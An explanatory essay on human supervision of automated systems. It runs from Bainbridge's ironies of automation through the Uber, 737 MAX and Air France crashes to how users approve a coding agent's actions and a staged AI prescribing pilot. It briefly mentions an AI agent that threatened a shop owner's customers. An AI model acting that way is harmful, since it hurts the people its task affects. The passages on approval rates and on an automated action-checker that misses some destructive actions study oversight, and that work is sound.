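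The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that.

Even watching is difficult. Experiments have shown that a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a plant uses a computer because it can consider more factors than a person can, and do so faster, no person can check its decisions as it makes them.

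The Wrights had the opposite problem, because the Flyer needed correcting about twice a second. Its pilot could not let his attention wander, and every flight gave him practice. Many operators in Bainbridge's day still had skills from running their plants by hand, but she worried that their successors would not. At one automated plant, night-shift operators switched the process to manual unless managers were there.

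Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Neither would prepare them for a fault nobody had imagined, so they would also need general strategies for solving problems. She thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that unfold within seconds. If designers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant. *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years* reviewed the later research in 2017.

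### Taking over from a car

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton put 26 people in a simulated car that drove itself at 70 miles an hour, occasionally asked them to take back control, and measured how long they took. The typical driver took about 4.5 seconds, or about 6 seconds while reading. The slowest took nearly 26 seconds, long enough for a real car at that speed to travel half a mile.

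Nothing was going wrong in these trials, so the drivers could take their time, and most would probably react faster in an emergency. But designers should account for the spread in response times, because 6 seconds for an unhurried handover would be too short for about half of the drivers who were reading. All the drivers in the trials also had a clear request to take over, whereas a safety driver in a test car may have to notice the problem unaided.

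On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

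| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Switches back to "other" and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
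| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle again, predicts a collision and holds off braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber's engineers had not designed it to allow for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although Uber's trainers used moving dummies to teach safety drivers to look out for people crossing there.

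The engineers had also worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they made it wait one second before braking in an emergency, without alerting the driver. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision. Uber had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the Volvo system avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

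The software therefore relied on Vasquez to prevent a collision, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to do so. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg in view, and needed about 2 seconds to stop. The investigators estimated that a driver had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start to respond.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on vigilance does not excuse her, because it concerns attention that fades over time, and the show was already playing when the car reached the public road.

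Vasquez's attention may also have declined more slowly, over many trips. People watch a machine less carefully the more reliable it seems, and she had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". That makes her lapse easier to understand, but it also makes Uber's conduct look worse, because a company can plan for typical lapses.

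Uber had good reason to expect its safety drivers to get distracted. Five months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second employee in each car. It had a camera facing every safety driver but rarely checked the recordings. In the checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy. After the crash, it brought back the second employee and installed cameras that sound an alert within seconds if the driver looks away.

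The NTSB, which does not assign blame, named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor oversight and risk assessment, where Herzberg chose to cross, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and Streetsblog SF's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) reports that prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company or its officials.

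*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in Vasquez's position to respond instantly. It is not. Vasquez would have had a strong excuse if Herzberg had stepped out from behind a van 1.2 seconds before impact. But she had even less time than that to respond only because she was looking at her phone.

### Pilots who had not been told

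The pilots in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes were paying full attention, but the first crew lacked information that Boeing could have given them. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS. If a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS turned the horizontal tail to push the nose down, and it could do so repeatedly. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual.

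On 29 October 2018 the sensor gave false readings on Lion Air flight 610 soon after take-off from Jakarta. MCAS kept pushing the nose down, and the captain brought it back up more than twenty times without learning what was moving the tail. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

MCAS was a simple feedback device that, like Sperry's stabiliser, corrected whatever error its sensor indicated. It didn't learn and had no aims of its own. The Lion Air pilots' excuse therefore doesn't depend on the machine having any special autonomy.

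The Lion Air crew's excuse comes from the knowledge condition. They had no reason to expect software that would keep pushing the nose down, whereas Wilbur Wright knew that his aircraft's nose might drop and had practised his response. Boeing had assumed that the crew would not need to know about the software because its effect resembled a familiar fault, which every 737 pilot learns to handle by flipping two cut-off switches. That assumption had some basis. The day before, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault, flipped the switches and landed safely, though a third pilot in the cockpit helped them.

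Boeing also had evidence that it was risky to assume pilots would react within about 4 seconds. The final report of the US House transportation committee, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes a simulator session years earlier in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to react and found the result "catastrophic".

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US regulator warned airlines about the fault. On 10 March 2019 the fault occurred on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and the crew flipped the switches. This stopped MCAS but also cut off the motor that moved the tail. The aircraft was going too fast for the crew to move the tail by hand, partly because they had left the engines at take-off power. When they turned the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. The warning had given the crew information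 the Lion Air pilots lacked, but by the time they acted on it, they no longer had enough control over the aircraft.

### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that an operator who had little control over a complex system can likewise absorb the blame when it fails. This protects the system's reputation, and with it the people who designed and managed the system.

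One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured its airspeed, so the autopilot switched off, and the computers no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. One pilot pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. As the wings met the air at steeper angles, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, as he should have, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again.

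News reports emphasised that the pilots had not understood what was happening. Elish points out that the two junior pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbuses, where they mainly monitored the systems, which illustrates Bainbridge's argument about lost practice. Airbus also knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

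In an earlier paper, *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015), Elish and Tim Hwang traced the history of autopilots and cruise control and found that people kept holding humans responsible even as machines took over more of their actions. A US federal rule has for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, even when computers do much of the flying. Under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the pilot then fails, the only recognised fault is the pilot's.

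Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated no dose. The press and the courts focused on the software and its manufacturer. Elish suggests this was partly because the facts emerged slowly and the technicians had no way to see the fault. After the 737 MAX crashes, US prosecutors charged Boeing, not the airlines.

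Blame can fall on the nearest person and still be deserved. Some operators fail in plain duties that they could easily have carried out, as Vasquez did. Elish wrote before the NTSB had finished its investigation, when it still seemed possible that Vasquez had been looking at the touchscreen that monitored the car. The final report ruled this out, which removed much of the case for treating her as a scapegoat.

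Elish's idea is more useful for explaining why nobody else was prosecuted. Within days of the crash, before investigators had examined the software, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Vasquez's guilt does not reduce Uber's. According to MIT Technology Review, Elish proposes that regulators also ask whether the safety driver's role is reasonable.

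### Approving what an agent does

A software agent can often wait for its supervisor to decide, but a car moving at 44 miles an hour cannot. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks by default for approval before it changes a file or runs a command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The user can take ten minutes to think before answering.

But a supervisor with plenty of time may still not use it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe people's tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. American diplomats quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) shared Wood's worry about operators "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes.

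Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of an agent's permission requests. Most of those requests may deserve approval, so the figure alone does not show that users are careless. Finding out whether they are would require slipping in some harmful requests and counting how many users approve.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision changes as users gain experience. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work), compared with about 5% for newer users.

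Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from checking every step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, since the most common reason for interrupting was to add missing technical context or correct the agent. The typical turn also lasts only about 45 seconds, so most users soon see what the agent has done. But the study measured how often people interrupted, not whether they interrupted at the right moments. People who found the agent unreliable may also have quit long before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting. Anthropic also sells the agent, used its own model to classify much of the data, and had data only on its own customers.

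In a separate sample, Anthropic judged that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). Someone approving 1,000 typical actions one by one would therefore see about eight that nobody could undo, and would probably give each of those more thought if the agent asked about nothing else. The shop owner whose agent threatened her customers needed it to stop for approval before sending the letters, but not before every search of her accounts.

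Someone or something still has to pick out the eight. Claude Code's auto mode gives this job to a second program, which checks each action to see if it is destructive. Willison thinks this is safer than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, because they tire of it, but notes that the second program would not have prevented the action in 11% of cases. The user now supervises two programs and has to notice when the second one fails, as Bainbridge's operators had to notice when an alarm failed.

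### A doctor who checks less over time

Utah is trying a planned version of the shift that Claude Code's users make informally. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. As Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews the system's decisions after it makes them. After that, the physician checks only a weekly sample.

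This job is much easier than Vasquez's. The physician can read each case without rushing and may still treat patients in person, which keeps the relevant skills in use. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so most mistakes should be mild, and a later review can often correct them.

The numbers limit what the early checks can reveal. If the AI made a certain mistake with 1% of patients, the chance that it would not appear among the first 100 is

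0.99^100 ≈ 37%

The chance that such a mistake does not appear falls to about 0.7% over the first 500 patients, so the second stage should catch it if the physician recognises it. But a mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 61% chance of not appearing among those 500, and a physician who sees only a sample after that may never come across it.

The physician's responsibility should change with each stage. A physician who approves a harmful prescription for the 50th patient could have stopped it. For the 300th patient, the physician can only respond afterwards, and is to blame for a careless review or for failing to report a pattern. For the 3,000th, the physician may never have seen the case, and responsibility for relying on samples lies mainly with Nolla Health and the officials who approved the schedule.

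### When it is fair to hold the operator responsible

It is fair to blame an operator for failing to prevent a harm if they had four things:

1. **Information.** They knew what kinds of failure to expect, and could see signs of this one.
2. **Time.** An attentive person could have noticed the problem, decided what to do and done it.
3. **Training.** They had practised the response, recently enough to carry it out under pressure.
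4. **Power.** They could have stopped or corrected the machine, or refused to run it, without paying an unreasonable price.

Someone who supervises a machine needs information to meet the knowledge condition for blame, and in practice needs the other three to meet the control condition. Vasquez had all four when the car left the garage. The Lion Air crew lacked the information and the training that depended on it, and the Ethiopian crew lost the power to correct the aircraft.

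An operator who gives up one of these things cannot use its absence as an excuse, just as Vasquez could not use the seconds she lost. If someone else took it away, much of the responsibility moves to whoever took it. For example, a manufacturer who leaves a system out of the manual limits what pilots can foresee.

Power is the condition employers can most easily grant on paper but withhold in practice. Suppose a robotaxi company asks an employee to watch thirty cars at once, and she knows she can follow only five. She has a stop button for each car, but she can't use it for a danger she hasn't seen. If she tells her manager and he insists, he is responsible for what she misses. If she says nothing, she shares the blame, because the company and its passengers are relying on supervision she knows she isn't providing. How much she shares depends on what she would have risked by speaking up.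 An employee who refuses a shift may lose her job, a risk the Wrights didn't face when they stayed on the ground because they disliked the wind.
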